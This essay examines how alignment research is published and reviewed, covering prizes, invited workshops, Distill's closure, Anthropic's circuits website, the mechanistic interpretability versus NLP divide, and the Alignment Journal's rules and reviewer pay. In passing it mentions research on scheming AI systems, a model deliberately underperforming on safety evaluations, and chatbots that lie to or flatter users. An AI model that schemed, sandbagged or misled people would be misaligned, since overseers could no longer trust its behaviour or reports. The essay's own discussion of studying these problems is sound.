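Well-known professors now openly support alignment research. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, has praised the field's workshops, for example. But six of them may not want to edit a journal. Nobody seems to have counted the great papers that top venues reject each year, and people would disagree about which ones were great. *An Alignment Journal*, which announces the journal that a group of researchers eventually started, says that conferences reportedly serve foundational work poorly, but that doesn't show how many great papers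 they reject. The new journal suggests that Ryan was right to take the chance of a rival seriously, though it may not be the worse journal that Ryan feared.

### Prizes, funders and friends

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) examines how people in AI safety come to share ideas about what is true and what matters. It covers community building through forums and career advice, forecasting of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. In the researchers' view, according to a talk summary from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), this culture fuses moral convictions with claims to knowledge, and members carry it into companies, universities and policy organisations.

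Prizes can perform many of a journal's functions. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, offered money for ideas on how to make a model's answers match its internal information, even when false answers would look better to its trainers. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. A newcomer could win recognition and several thousand dollars within weeks, without a degree or a finished paper. But the Center both set the problem and judged the proposals, so someone who thought it was the wrong problem had little chance of winning.

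Ahmed and colleagues didn't examine parallel communities in depth, so their study can't show that AI safety is more closed than other young fields. Conservation biologists also combined moral convictions with factual claims.

Transformer gives other reasons for concern. Much of the field's money comes from a small group of donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Many researchers live in the San Francisco Bay Area or London, where colleagues are often also friends, housemates or partners. Criticising a popular idea may therefore mean criticising a friend, a possible employer and a funder's favourite project.

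Transformer also cites a paper that warns of groupthink in research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. The paper compares this work with 1970s experiments on teaching language to apes. Some researchers believed their animals were forming sentences in sign language, until a close look at video recordings suggested that one famous chimpanzee had mostly been copying its teachers. The comparison is a useful warning, but outsiders can check AI experiments more easily, because anyone with access to the same model can repeat the test without having to raise and train an animal.

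### A proposed code for safety research

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that the usual standards of AI research don't suit alignment, even when researchers follow them. Most AI researchers try to show that a system can do something, and report its average performance, but alignment researchers often need to show that a system won't do something, even in rare cases or when it is trying to deceive them. If a model behaves well in 99.9 percent of tests, the failures in the other 0.1 percent may matter most.

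The paper, from July 2026, proposes a code of eight principles, with a scoring guide that journals, funders and companies could apply to safety papers. It also sets out levels of disclosure, so that authors can withhold dangerous or commercially sensitive details and still let someone check their claims. To find out how far current work falls short, Navaie read ten alignment papers and looked for five practices:

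| Practice | Papers out of ten |
|---|---|
| Discusses remaining risks or uncertainty | 9 |
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 |
| Meets the standard for transparency | 1 |
| Reports results completely | 1 |
| Cites independent verification of its central claim | 0 |

Navaie treats the last row as the most important result and concludes that independent verification can't be common in the field, but the evidence is too weak to show that. With only ten papers, the true share could be as high as 28 percent. More importantly, a new paper can rarely cite an independent replication of its main claim, because others haven't had a chance to attempt one. Papers in most sciences would probably do badly on this test, and Navaie had no comparison group. Looking for later replications of papers that are several years old would be more informative.

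Navaie also reports that ratings of eight papers with the scoring guide agreed well (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). People can apply the guide consistently, but their agreement doesn't show that high-scoring papers are more often right.

The code also needs someone to enforce it. A journal can refuse a paper until the authors arrange an outside check, but the forum's members can post whatever they like. Navaie recognises that whoever adopts the rules first will be at a disadvantage, since authors can go to a venue with looser requirements.

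### Workshops by invitation

Alignment researchers also met in person, often by invitation. Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) noted in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* that laboratories such as OpenAI regularly hosted invited technical talks on safety. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, now runs a series of Alignment Workshops. According to its *Past Events* page, 80 machine learning researchers attended the first, in San Francisco in February 2023. The eighth was in Seoul in July 2026.

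FAR.AI held at least four of the eight workshops near a major machine learning conference and around the same dates. A professor already going to NeurIPS could attend for a day or two without another flight. This probably brought in people who would never have joined LessWrong, and it partly answers David's worry about isolation.

Workshop organisers decide who hears early results, who gets to have lunch with people who have jobs and grants to offer, and which subjects get a session. The December 2023 workshop in New Orleans covered human oversight of AI, interpretability, robustness and governance. Much like a journal's scope statement, such a list shows guests which problems the organisers think are important.

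A workshop can help create a research programme. In April 2024, FAR.AI held an invited workshop in Berkeley for scientists who had separately arrived at similar ideas for giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. They wrote a position paper setting out the principles of what they called "Guaranteed Safe AI". Three months later, the approach was one of the topics at the Alignment Workshop in Vienna. Ideas rarely move that fast through journals. But scientists who doubted that such guarantees were possible would have had little influence on the paper if they weren't at the Berkeley workshop.

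Journals notify authors whose papers they reject, but people whom FAR.AI doesn't invite may never know they were considered, and outsiders can't compare them with the people who were invited. This matters more as newcomers arrive. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a guide for mathematicians entering the field, lists only two sets of meetings: FAR.AI's workshops and ILIAD, a conference on mathematical approaches to alignment that has started its own proceedings.

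### Whether new ideas need shelter

In 2007, the philosopher Kevin Zollman used a simple model to illustrate a good argument for letting a small group develop an idea before outsiders judge it. In the model, scientists choose between an old method whose success rate they know and a new one that is slightly better. Each scientist uses whichever method looks better so far and learns from the results of others in their network. If everyone sees everyone's results, a few unlucky early trials can lead the whole community to drop the new method, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. If each scientist sees only a few colleagues' results, some are more likely to keep using the new method long enough to discover that it works. The community takes longer to agree but is more often right.

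Sarita Rosenstock and two colleagues showed in 2017 that this benefit appears mainly when the problem is hard, for instance when the two methods are almost equally good or there are few scientists and little data. Alignment arguably fitted that description in 2018. Academic hostility was also a problem. Hase wrote in 2021 that candidates for professorships avoided mentioning long-term AI safety in their job talks because they expected that raising it would lose them the offer.

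But Zollman's model supports having several loosely connected groups, whereas the forum's founders wanted a single hub. If most alignment researchers read the same posts and attend the same workshops, a persuasive but mistaken early argument can spread to nearly all of them, and outsiders are less likely to correct it. Forum members disagreed openly and worked on rival approaches, which reduces this danger. But nothing Krueger told Transformer suggests that the forum's arguments often reached sceptics in the wider field.

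Sheltering work from outside review is also easier to defend when it is temporary. Conference reviewers eventually checked parts of the ideas behind debate and *Risks from Learned Optimization*, but many forum posts have influenced what people work on without any such check. Academic hostility is a weaker excuse now that safety is popular with students and conferences have tracks for it. Speed is a better reason to keep the forum, but authors can post first and get an outside review later. LessWrong already asks its users to review each year's best posts. Most of those users belong to the same community as the authors, so the forum would need to find, and probably pay, reviewers from outside it.

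## How interpretability lost a journal and divided into two communities

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network. A network is made of many simple units, called neurons, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them, called weights. Developers can read every weight, but reading billions of numbers doesn't explain why the network gave a particular answer. Alignment researchers want to know why because a model could behave well in tests for reasons that won't hold later.

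In January 2021, when alignment researchers were debating whether to start a journal, those who worked on interpretability already had a suitable one in *Distill*, but its editors suspended it that July.

### What Distill published

According to Wikipedia's entry on *Distill*, Google, OpenAI, DeepMind and Y Combinator Research set up the journal in March 2017. It covered machine learning in general, and its articles were web pages with interactive diagrams. In Gabriel Goh's article on momentum, a technique for speeding up training, readers could drag a slider to see how training changed. *Distill* also offered $10,000 prizes for outstanding work in explaining ideas.

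Greydanus (2020), in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, credited *Distill* with reducing "research debt". Researchers publish so quickly that many papers are badly written, soon out of date or wrong. The journal gathered the most important ideas and explained them clearly.

Chris Olah, one of the three editors-in-chief, also published his interpretability research there. In a 2017 article, he and two colleagues showed how to find out what a neuron in an image-recognition network responds to, by starting with random noise and adjusting the picture until the neuron responded as strongly as possible. From March 2020 to April 2021, the journal ran a series called the Circuits thread, in which OpenAI researchers examined one such network in detail. They found, for example, that a neuron that responds to cars takes its input from neurons that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. The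 connections are weighted so that it responds more to windows at the top of the picture and wheels at the bottom. The researchers called a connected group of neurons like this a circuit.

*Distill*'s editors treated a careful description of one network as a contribution in itself, where a typical machine learning reviewer might have asked how the work made the network more accurate. The new Alignment Journal, by contrast, desk-rejects purely descriptive interpretability results.

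Outside reviewers assessed the articles and could sign their reports or stay anonymous. The journal posted the reports online. Editors also helped authors redesign their diagrams and rewrite their text, so the journal published few papers. *Distill* (2018) reported only 12 by then. The prize had attracted 59 entries, but several were lecture series many hours long, and the editors had no good way to judge them.

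### Why the editors stopped

In July 2021 *Distill*'s editors announced a one-year break that they might extend indefinitely, and the journal has not reopened. They had founded it because they thought good explanations suffered from not counting as real publications, and they expected that publishing them in a journal would give authors academic credit and lead them to write more (*Distill*, 2021).

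After four years the editors no longer believed this. In their experience, open-minded institutions took a good article seriously wherever it appeared, and conservative ones ignored it even in a journal. The main obstacles for authors were the effort and the unusual mix of scientific and design skills that an article required. The editors gave no figures, but their experience supports the worry in the 2021 debate that a new journal would have too little prestige to help its authors.

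The work also exhausted the editors. On some early articles, they spent more than 50 hours helping the author, unpaid and on top of their jobs. Their advice often came too late, because the author had already settled the article's foundations. An editor who had coached an author for weeks might then have to reject the result. Some authors offered editors co-authorship, which would have rewarded them fairly but made them judges of their own papers.

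Few people had both the skills and the interest to write for *Distill*, so the editors wrote a good share of the articles themselves. Critics saw this as self-promotion, so the editors avoided publishing several of their own pieces that they thought would have been valuable to readers.

The editors concluded that most authors would do better to self-publish online after asking colleagues for comments. They found this informal review faster and more helpful, because the author has a reason to organise it quickly and the reviewer is helping someone they know. But newcomers without contacts miss out on it, as they did on the Alignment Forum. The editors acknowledged that journals can give these newcomers feedback, but suspected that journals do it badly.

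The editors still wanted criticism, but suggested concentrating review on papers that were important or controversial. In 2019 the journal had published several groups' comments on a disputed paper about how tiny changes to an image can fool a network, along with the authors' replies. The editors found that reviewers worked far harder on discussions like this than on routine reviews.

### How Anthropic publishes its own research

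Several of the Circuits researchers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and began studying language models. Since December 2021 they have published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website that lists the *Distill* series as its predecessor. Olah and Shan Carter, another of *Distill*'s editors-in-chief, have both written for it. The articles look much like *Distill*'s, but Anthropic decides what is published.

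The site carries both long articles and short notes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) asks readers to treat the notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, "rather than a mature paper". Some describe small results that the team never expects to write up. A journal would not publish these, but knowing about them can save other researchers time. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) repeats the warning and names a member of the team as editor of one note.

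Anthropic has invited outsiders to comment on some of its longer articles. A 2022 article on simplified models, for example, ended with comments and replications from outside researchers, including one at Redwood Research, a safety organisation. The comments help readers, but Anthropic chooses who writes them, and nobody outside the company can stop an article from being published.

Outsiders can also repeat the work after publication. In 2025 Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method that maps how features inside a model affect one another as it produces an answer. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for instance, the model first represented Texas and then used that to reach Austin. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the method on a case where researchers already knew what it should find. Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen,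 who had led the original research, later replicated and extended it with colleagues and people from Google DeepMind, Goodfire and two other organisations. This second check was therefore not fully independent.

These teams could test the method on models whose weights are public. They couldn't check what Anthropic had reported about its own model, Claude, because only Anthropic has the weights. Outside researchers can't check later articles about Claude either. One from July 2026, listed by RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, reports that Claude has a small set of internal representations it can describe and control. Anthropic sells Claude, so it has a stake in what people believe about the model.

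### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Olah called this style of research "mechanistic interpretability". He was working in computer vision, where most interpretability researchers then made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect a network's answer. Critics had begun to doubt these maps, and Olah wanted a separate name for research that traces how a network computes its answer.

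The name caused confusion when the Circuits researchers began studying language models, because natural language processing (NLP) researchers had been looking inside them since about 2016. The NLP researchers' workshop, BlackboxNLP, first met in November 2018 and quickly became one of the most popular in the field. In July 2020 the main NLP conference added a track for interpretability, according to a timeline by Wiegreffe (2024).

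Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found that people now use the word in four ways:

- In the narrow technical sense, it covers research that identifies cause and effect inside a network.
- In the broad technical sense, it covers any research on a network's internals.
- In the narrow cultural sense, it covers whatever people from the mechanistic community produce.
- In the broad cultural sense, it covers all interpretability research.

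If two NLP professors find that activity in one layer of a model correlates with whether a word is plural, their paper is mechanistic in the broad technical sense. It is mechanistic in the narrow technical sense only if they also change that activity and show that the model's output changes. The narrow cultural sense excludes their paper whatever methods they use, because they come from NLP. Some researchers want an even stricter technical definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output, which would exclude most of the early research that was called mechanistic.

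Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the cultural meanings to the field's history. Many of the newcomers came from outside NLP or even outside machine learning, drawn by arguments that AI could threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results at invited workshops and on blogs, chat servers, and sites such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Some alignment researchers opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous AI. Many NLP researchers therefore didn't know the newcomers existed, and the newcomers may have assumed that NLP researchers weren't interested because they didn't take part in the forums.

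Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in mechanistic interpretability, wrote in a popular 2022 guide that the field "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and research taste. He classed activation patching as a mechanistic technique. Researchers use it to copy activity from one run of a model into another and see which parts affect the answer. But he credited the technique to a 2022 paper that he classed as non-mechanistic, and two other groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

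When the newcomers began publishing at conferences, NLP researchers complained that the new papers ignored earlier work. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, said one paper had failed to engage with about five years of research. Jacob Andreas of MIT joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Probing means training a simple program to read information, such as a word's grammatical role, from a model's internal activity.

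Saphra and Wiegreffe are NLP researchers themselves, and much of their evidence for the dispute comes from social media posts. They didn't count how often mechanistic papers leave out relevant earlier work, but they point out that popular guides to the field often start their history of language models in 2021 or 2022, so a student who relied on one could easily miss what came before.

### Sparse autoencoders in 2018 and 2023

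Sparse coding is one of the ideas that NLP researchers had explored earlier. It addresses the problem that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In one small language model, for example, a neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that converts the model's activity into a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, from which it can reconstruct the original. Researchers hope each number will stand for one thing.

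Anant Subramanian and colleagues used this method in 2018 on word vectors, which represent the meanings of words as lists of numbers. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used it in 2023 on the language model with the confusing neuron, and many other teams soon used it too.

| | Subramanian and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Published | At a general AI conference | On Anthropic's website |
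| Studied | One fixed vector for each word | Activity of 512 neurons as a model read text |
| Length of the new list | 1,000 numbers | 4,096 in the main analysis |
| Tested whether each number had a clear meaning | People picked out the word that didn't belong | People rated what made each number rise |
| Further test | Whether the new vectors were useful in other tasks | Whether raising a number changed what the model wrote |

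The method was not new in 2023, but Bricken's team applied it to a model's activity, which is more difficult because that activity depends on the sentence. A fixed vector for "bank" is the same whether the sentence is about rivers or money. Raising one of the new numbers could also make the model produce the matching kind of text, which is evidence of cause and effect. Part of this advance dated from 2021, when Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied sparse coding to the activity of a language model reading sentences.

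Saphra and Wiegreffe also concede that the discovery of induction heads went beyond earlier work. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that fetch information from earlier in the text. NLP researchers had described what individual heads do, and Anthropic's researchers then showed how pairs of them work together. After the letters "ABABA", such a pair finds an earlier A and predicts the B that followed it.

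Ignoring older research does more harm when that research contains a warning. NLP researchers had learned that many early probes seemed to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones, so a successful probe proved little without a comparison. Bricken's team compared their model with one that had random weights. But in 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders could get similar interpretability scores on random and trained models, so many later studies that relied on those scores needed the same comparison.

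### The workshops since 2024

Mechanistic interpretability researchers held their first workshop at a major machine learning conference, ICML, in July 2024. The workshop invited position pieces and explanations of difficult concepts as well as new results (ICML, 2024), so it was open to some of the kinds of work *Distill* used to publish. It is non-archival, and by 2026 it also welcomed papers already accepted at the main conference (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, 2026).

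| Mechanistic workshop | Submissions |
|---|---|
| ICML 2024 | 143 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 320 |
| ICML 2026 | 801 |

*Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* (Lee and Arcuschin Moreno) reports that more than 600 people attended the workshop in 2025. BlackboxNLP, the older workshop, received 99 submissions that year, less than a third as many as the newer one, and accepted 28 full papers, 26 short abstracts and three papers from a contest (BlackboxNLP, 2025).

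AI-written papers probably account for some of the mechanistic workshop's growth. In 2026 its chairs often could not tell what an abstract claimed after reading it three times. They desk-rejected 59 submissions for incomprehensible abstracts or invented references. The venue had room for only about 200 posters, so they accepted some other good papers as online posters. The chairs also ran the reviews through an AI-text detector, which flagged 17 percent as entirely AI-written. On 24 papers that looked AI-written and had both AI-written and human reviews, scores were 1.38 points higher on average in the AI-written reviews. The sample is small and detectors make mistakes, but the difference suggests that AI-written reviews make it harder to filter out bad papers.

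A workshop is also less secure than a journal, because its organisers must reapply each time. Neu and Paquette (2026) explain in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* that they chose 44 workshops from 247 proposals without outside reviewers. They admit that their final choices partly reflected personal taste, and that they sometimes had to choose between an established group and a new one proposing the same topic.

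The two communities now work together more than they did in 2023. The 2025 BlackboxNLP programme listed mechanistic interpretability first among its topics and included a talk on a circuit-tracing tool by a team that included Lindsey and Ameisen. BlackboxNLP also held a contest for finding circuits, based on a shared benchmark. The 23 people who presented the benchmark at ICML in 2025 included Wiegreffe, two BlackboxNLP organisers and an organiser of the mechanistic workshop. Belinkov recommended the mechanistic workshop in a talk, *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*. Heimersheim, Ortega and colleagues (2025), who published a long list of the field's open problems, also come from both communities.

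The workshops deserve only part of the credit. BlackboxNLP had invited mechanistic researchers to a panel in 2023, and Gabriele Sarti, now one of its organisers, helped run a "Mechanistic Interpretability Social" at ICLR in 2024 (Sarti and Prakash, *Mechanistic Interpretability Social*). A change in publication rules may also have helped. Until 2024, the main NLP conferences restricted authors from posting preprints around the time of review, which discouraged people who were used to sharing results at once.

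Funding and student interest gave NLP researchers another reason to adopt the newcomers' label. Charities linked to effective altruism had given millions of dollars for mechanistic research, and Saphra and Wiegreffe report that students were eager to work on it. The label has continued to spread. NEMI (2026), a regional meeting, held its third edition in Boston in August, and well-known NLP researchers are among the organisers of Dagstuhl's 2027 seminar, *Mechanistic Interpretation of Generative AI Models*. But researchers who use the same label may not read one another's papers, and nobody seems to have measured how many authors or reviewers the two main workshops share.

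By 2026 mechanistic researchers were also arguing among themselves. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno built their workshop's programme around a debate between "ambitious" researchers, who hope to reverse-engineer whole networks, and "pragmatic" ones, who use whatever methods help with a practical problem. None of the 102 workshops that NeurIPS (2026) accepted for December has "mechanistic" in its title, although several concern interpretability. One of them, *Interpretability as a Science* (Sridhar, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), is on December 11 in Sydney and aims at more rigorous foundations for understanding language models. NeurIPS doesn't name the proposals it rejected, so it's possible that the mechanistic organisers didn't apply.

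BlackboxNLP's organisers have also turned to rigour, with a special track at the October 2026 meeting in Budapest on whether published findings hold up (BlackboxNLP, 2026). Its challenge asked participants to compare published results with random and trivial baselines, and to repeat them on other datasets and in other languages (BlackboxNLP, 2026). But the challenge was for work published in the NLP community, which, read strictly, excludes many of the findings that mechanistic researchers have published only on forums or a company's own website.

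## The Alignment Journal and its written rules on what counts

Alignment researchers founded the Alignment Journal in 2026. Its editors mainly want theory, and they will publish little of the interpretability research that now appears on forums and company websites. They have also written down what they will reject, in more detail than most editors do, so researchers can make a reasonable guess about whether a paper will be accepted before they submit it.

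### From announcement to opening

Jess Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, and Dan MacKinlay, a former research scientist at Australia's national information technology laboratory, announced the project in early 2026 as its managing editors. Riedel told readers to expect the first submissions in April at the earliest, and hoped eventually to publish papers about a month after submission. On April 7, a second post, *An Alignment Journal*, proposed how the journal would work. By early September, the managing editors had recruited a board, published the rules and begun inviting researchers whose papers they had selected. On October 22, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that anyone could submit.

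In the April proposals on the Alignment Journal's blog, the founders argued that no existing venue suits alignment research well. They said that editors of traditional journals work slowly and often don't know the alignment literature. Machine learning conferences overemphasise short-term capabilities, and their reviewers are rushed and weakly motivated. A workshop paper does little for its author's career because it isn't a formal publication. Forum posts appear immediately, but only the most popular get deep expert review. Posts on the AI Alignment Forum averaged four or five comments, which is consistent with that last complaint.

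The founders chose a journal even though most machine learning researchers prefer conferences. They wanted to publish continuously and thought organising a meeting would distract them from reviewing. Conference organisers save effort by having authors review one another's submissions, but this helps less when editors want reviewers from other disciplines.

A week after the launch, the editors of the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which covers programs that learn from rewards, dropped their single yearly deadline for similar reasons. They said that assigning all reviewers at once had led them to choose people by availability and not necessarily by expertise. Authors whose papers are accepted by a set date will still present them at the next annual conference, so a field can drop the yearly deadline and keep the meeting.

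### What the founders learned from ODYSSEY

The founders had already tried some of their ideas at ILIAD, a conference series begun in 2024 on the mathematical side of alignment, according to ILIAD's *Announcing*. For the 2025 meeting, called ODYSSEY, ILIAD planned peer-reviewed proceedings and offered featured talks to authors whose papers reviewers provisionally accepted.

Reviewers could earn $200 for a useful review or $400 for an excellent one. One reviewer of each accepted paper could earn another $100 by writing a "reviewer abstract", a summary of the paper's contents and flaws for readers. The organisers put the cost at about $850 a paper, for 2.5 reviews averaging $300 each and one reviewer abstract. If every review was at least useful, that average would mean the editors rated half of them excellent.

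Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but responded more slowly after the conference. The organisers wondered whether to pay for the whole exchange with authors rather than only the first report, but they couldn't separate the effect of the money from that of the conference deadlines. By April 2026 they had not made the payments or asked reviewers about them. ODYSSEY therefore provides little evidence on whether paying people improves their reviews.

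The summaries went better. The organisers had feared that authors and reviewers would quarrel over the wording, but few did. Abram Demski's paper is about when an agent that follows a certain decision theory would choose not to modify itself. In the summary, the philosopher Daniel Herrmann explained what Demski had proved, then warned that the theorems relied on strong assumptions and that some readers "may find the proofs anticlimactic". An anonymous reviewer described a result by John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson as a useful but fairly straightforward extension of known results. Authors seldom include such assessments in their own abstracts. The organisers picked these examples to advertise the idea, so other summaries may be less candid.

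### The deletion test and the three criteria

In September the Alignment Journal's editors asked authors for a claim whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". For example, few people would need a finding that a certain chatbot lied in 12 percent of test conversations if its developer withdrew the chatbot. But a proof that nobody can rule out a certain kind of lying by looking only at a model's answers would matter as much as before.

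The editors list several kinds of claim that can pass, including theorems, formal frameworks, protocols with an analysed guarantee, and conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong". Authors may use experiments to support or question such a claim. The debate proposal and *Risks from Learned Optimization* would both have had a reasonable chance of passing.

A paper that passes this test must also meet three criteria:

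- **Correctness.** Proofs must be right and methods rigorous. Authors must give each caveat a prominence that matches its seriousness, in the abstract if necessary.
- **Insight.** The paper must improve people's principled understanding of intelligent systems. A better benchmark score doesn't generally count. The paper need not be novel in the strict sense, so a good synthesis can qualify.
- **Value.** For at least some alignment researchers, the paper should be the most valuable thing they could read now.

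The rule on caveats partly addresses Koblitz and Menezes's complaint that cryptographers oversold theorems with weak guarantees. But reviewers can't use it to judge whether a theorem's assumptions describe a danger that anyone faces. That question falls under value, the vaguest criterion. Nearly any competent paper might pass if "some alignment researchers" can mean three people, but few would if it means thirty.

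The editors decline papers without review if they clearly fail these criteria. Their common cases are:

- interpretability results that report what the authors found in a model, without a formal claim about what such findings can establish
- tests of a model's capabilities or tendencies, without a theoretical or conceptual advance
- benchmarks and datasets
- unprincipled training techniques that the authors judge mainly by performance
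- attacks and defences that don't engage with theory
- research agendas and position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution
- surveys without deep synthesis.

The entry on interpretability would exclude most of the Circuits articles in *Distill*. It might allow Heap and colleagues' finding that sparse autoencoders can score about as well on random networks as on trained ones, since this limits what anyone can conclude from such scores.

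For now, the journal is also unlikely to review even a high-quality paper on human-AI interaction, cognitive science and mathematical psychology, security engineering, or the societal impacts, ethics and governance of AI.

The editors say they especially welcome "rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in frontier AI systems", which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the rules because a study of one frontier model seems to fail the deletion test. They probably mean experiments that teach something general. Langosco's experiment with the coin would pass on that reading, because it showed that a program can competently pursue the wrong goal, which matters beyond that particular video game. A table showing how often five current chatbots mislead their users probably wouldn't pass. Many papers fall between these two examples, and an author can't tell from the text where the editors would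 draw the line.

### Five invented papers

The table illustrates the effect of these rules with five invented papers. It gives the verdict each would probably receive at the Alignment Journal and at the alignment track of AAAI's January 2026 meeting, based on each venue's published criteria.

| Paper | Alignment Journal | AAAI alignment track |
|---|---|---|
| Impossibility theorem | Full review, good chance | Full review, good chance |
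| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Desk rejection | Full review, fair chance |
| Benchmark | Desk rejection | Full review, good chance |
| Failed formalization | Full review, fair chance | Full review, poor chance |
| Governance proposal | Probably no review | Full review, fair chance |

The impossibility theorem shows that an overseer who checks only a small share of a system's actions can't guarantee good behaviour unless certain conditions hold. The journal's editors list impossibility results among the work they want. AAAI's reviewers required an evaluation showing that the work helps achieve or understand alignment, and a proof about the limits of oversight should meet that requirement. They accepted Aran Nayebi's analysis of the limits on agreement between people and AI systems.

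In the dangerous-capability evaluation, researchers test whether a named model can help a novice break into a company's network. A government might find this the most useful of the five papers, but little of it would remain if everything specific to that model were removed. The researchers could improve their chances at the journal by adding an argument about when a low score is good evidence of safety, given that a model might deliberately do badly. That general argument would then be the paper's contribution, and the test would be an example of it.

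The benchmark has 2,000 questions that test whether models flatter their users. The journal's list excludes it by name. AAAI's reviewers accepted several papers that mention benchmarks in their titles.

In the failed formalization, researchers try to define manipulation mathematically. Every version either counts ordinary teaching as manipulation or misses flattery, and they explain why. Most machine learning reviewers would ask what the method achieved. The journal's editors invite formalization attempts that failed "for an articulable reason", and such a paper could save others months of work. It would still have to meet the value criterion, so it would need to attempt a definition that people want.

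The governance proposal is a licensing scheme for companies that train very large models. AAAI invited papers on policy and published one by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim on reporting AI incidents. The journal's editors would probably reject the proposal because of its topic. But the journal welcomes mechanism design, the mathematical study of rules and incentives, so the proposal's authors could submit a proof that a certain scheme gives companies a reason to report accidents honestly. They could also try The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research instead of publishing papers and, according to its *Research candidates for evaluation*, covers AI governance.

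The two sets of criteria give clearly different results for four of the five papers. This is mostly good for authors, because they can try one venue if their work doesn't suit the other. Cortes and Lawrence gave the same reason when they suggested that committees should make different mistakes. However, the AAAI track accepts papers only once a year, and nobody has promised to repeat it indefinitely.

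### Why the scope stops where it does

Soon after the announcement, someone who wanted to submit speculative philosophy asked about the journal's scope. Riedel answered that the journal can review work in a field well only with a good editor in that field, so the scope would depend on whom it could recruit. Under the September rules, the editors' expertise still influences the choice of topics.

The journal's list of welcome subjects resembles its board members' research interests. Vanessa Kosoy, who wants mathematical guarantees for safe agents, works on learning theory and decision theory. Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford studies the role of information theory in machine learning. Daniel Murfet applies a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to neural networks.

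But a lack of expertise doesn't explain all the exclusions. Tim Rudner, a senior editor, lists AI governance among his research interests. Seth Lazar, also a senior editor, is a philosopher who has written extensively about AI's effects on power and politics. Andrew Saxe applies his theory of deep learning to psychology. The journal could have found reviewers for at least some papers on governance and cognitive science.

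Riedel's second reason fits these cases better. A new mathematical or technical journal takes a risk if it also publishes work judged by less objective standards, especially in a field whose boundaries people dispute, because "even a slight perception of softness could hurt us". This is boundary-work in Gieryn's sense. The founders want respect from academics who distrust alignment research, and they expect to earn it sooner with theorems than with policy papers. Riedel acknowledged that importance is subjective even in pure mathematics, and suggested that separate sections for mathematical, empirical and philosophical work might help later.

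The organisers described a looser rule for ILIAD, the journal's sister project. They told a prospective author that they would probably review a paper if its topic was worth studying and no other venue could review it much better. They thought almost all interpretability research already had good journals, which is surprising given that *Distill* has closed. They encouraged both topics the author asked about, which were applying percolation theory (the study of how connections spread through a network) to game theory and a taxonomy of definitions of "agent".

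Other organisations took account of the Alignment Journal's scope before the journal had published anything. In April, staff at The Unjournal asked in *Team Discussion* (2026) whether to cover more technical AI safety research without duplicating the journal. If The Unjournal leaves theory to the journal, and the journal later fails or narrows its scope, theoretical papers could lose two sources of review.

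### Paying reviewers

Most journals don't pay reviewers. The Alignment Journal's founders proposed paying $500 to $2,000 for most reviews, and gave a formula as a starting point. A reviewer would get $100 plus $20 for each page of the main text, and the editor would double this sum for an excellent review. The reviewer would also get $100 for each week the review arrived ahead of a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the summary for readers.

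For a 20-page paper, the basic sum is $500. A reviewer would earn $600 for a standard review delivered a week early. For an excellent review delivered two weeks early, the reviewer would earn $1,000, plus $200 for speed and $300 for the summary, or $1,500 in all. The founders expected to spend about $3,000 a paper, more than three times what ODYSSEY budgeted. They considered this reasonable because a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

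Some evidence suggests that paying reviewers makes them faster. In 2014 Raj Chetty, Emmanuel Saez and László Sándor published an experiment with 1,500 reviewers at the *Journal of Public Economics*. Reviewers offered $100 for meeting a four-week deadline were faster than those given the same deadline without payment. The money had little or no effect on the quality of the reports or on how many people agreed to review. Tenured professors responded less to cash than other reviewers did. The Alignment Journal's founders hope that payment will also improve quality. The experiment offers little support for that, though it didn't test a bonus for good reviews.

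Paying reviewers by the page gives editors on a budget a reason to prefer short papers. The founders accept this, because a long paper takes more of a reviewer's time and should justify it. But a standard review of a paper with 100 pages of main text would cost $2,100 before any bonus, and long theoretical papers, like the one on logical induction, are among the hardest for conferences to handle. The founders said they might cap the number of pages that count toward payment.

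A reviewer hoping to earn the extra $500 quality bonus may hesitate to contradict an editor who seems to like a paper. The founders worry that editors could favour friends, and that reviewers might suspect a link between a positive verdict and a larger payment. The speed bonus is smaller but more certain, so it could tempt a reviewer to skim a difficult proof. Cryptographers took seven years to notice the gap in the 1994 security proof for RSA encryption, and a four-week deadline would not have helped much.

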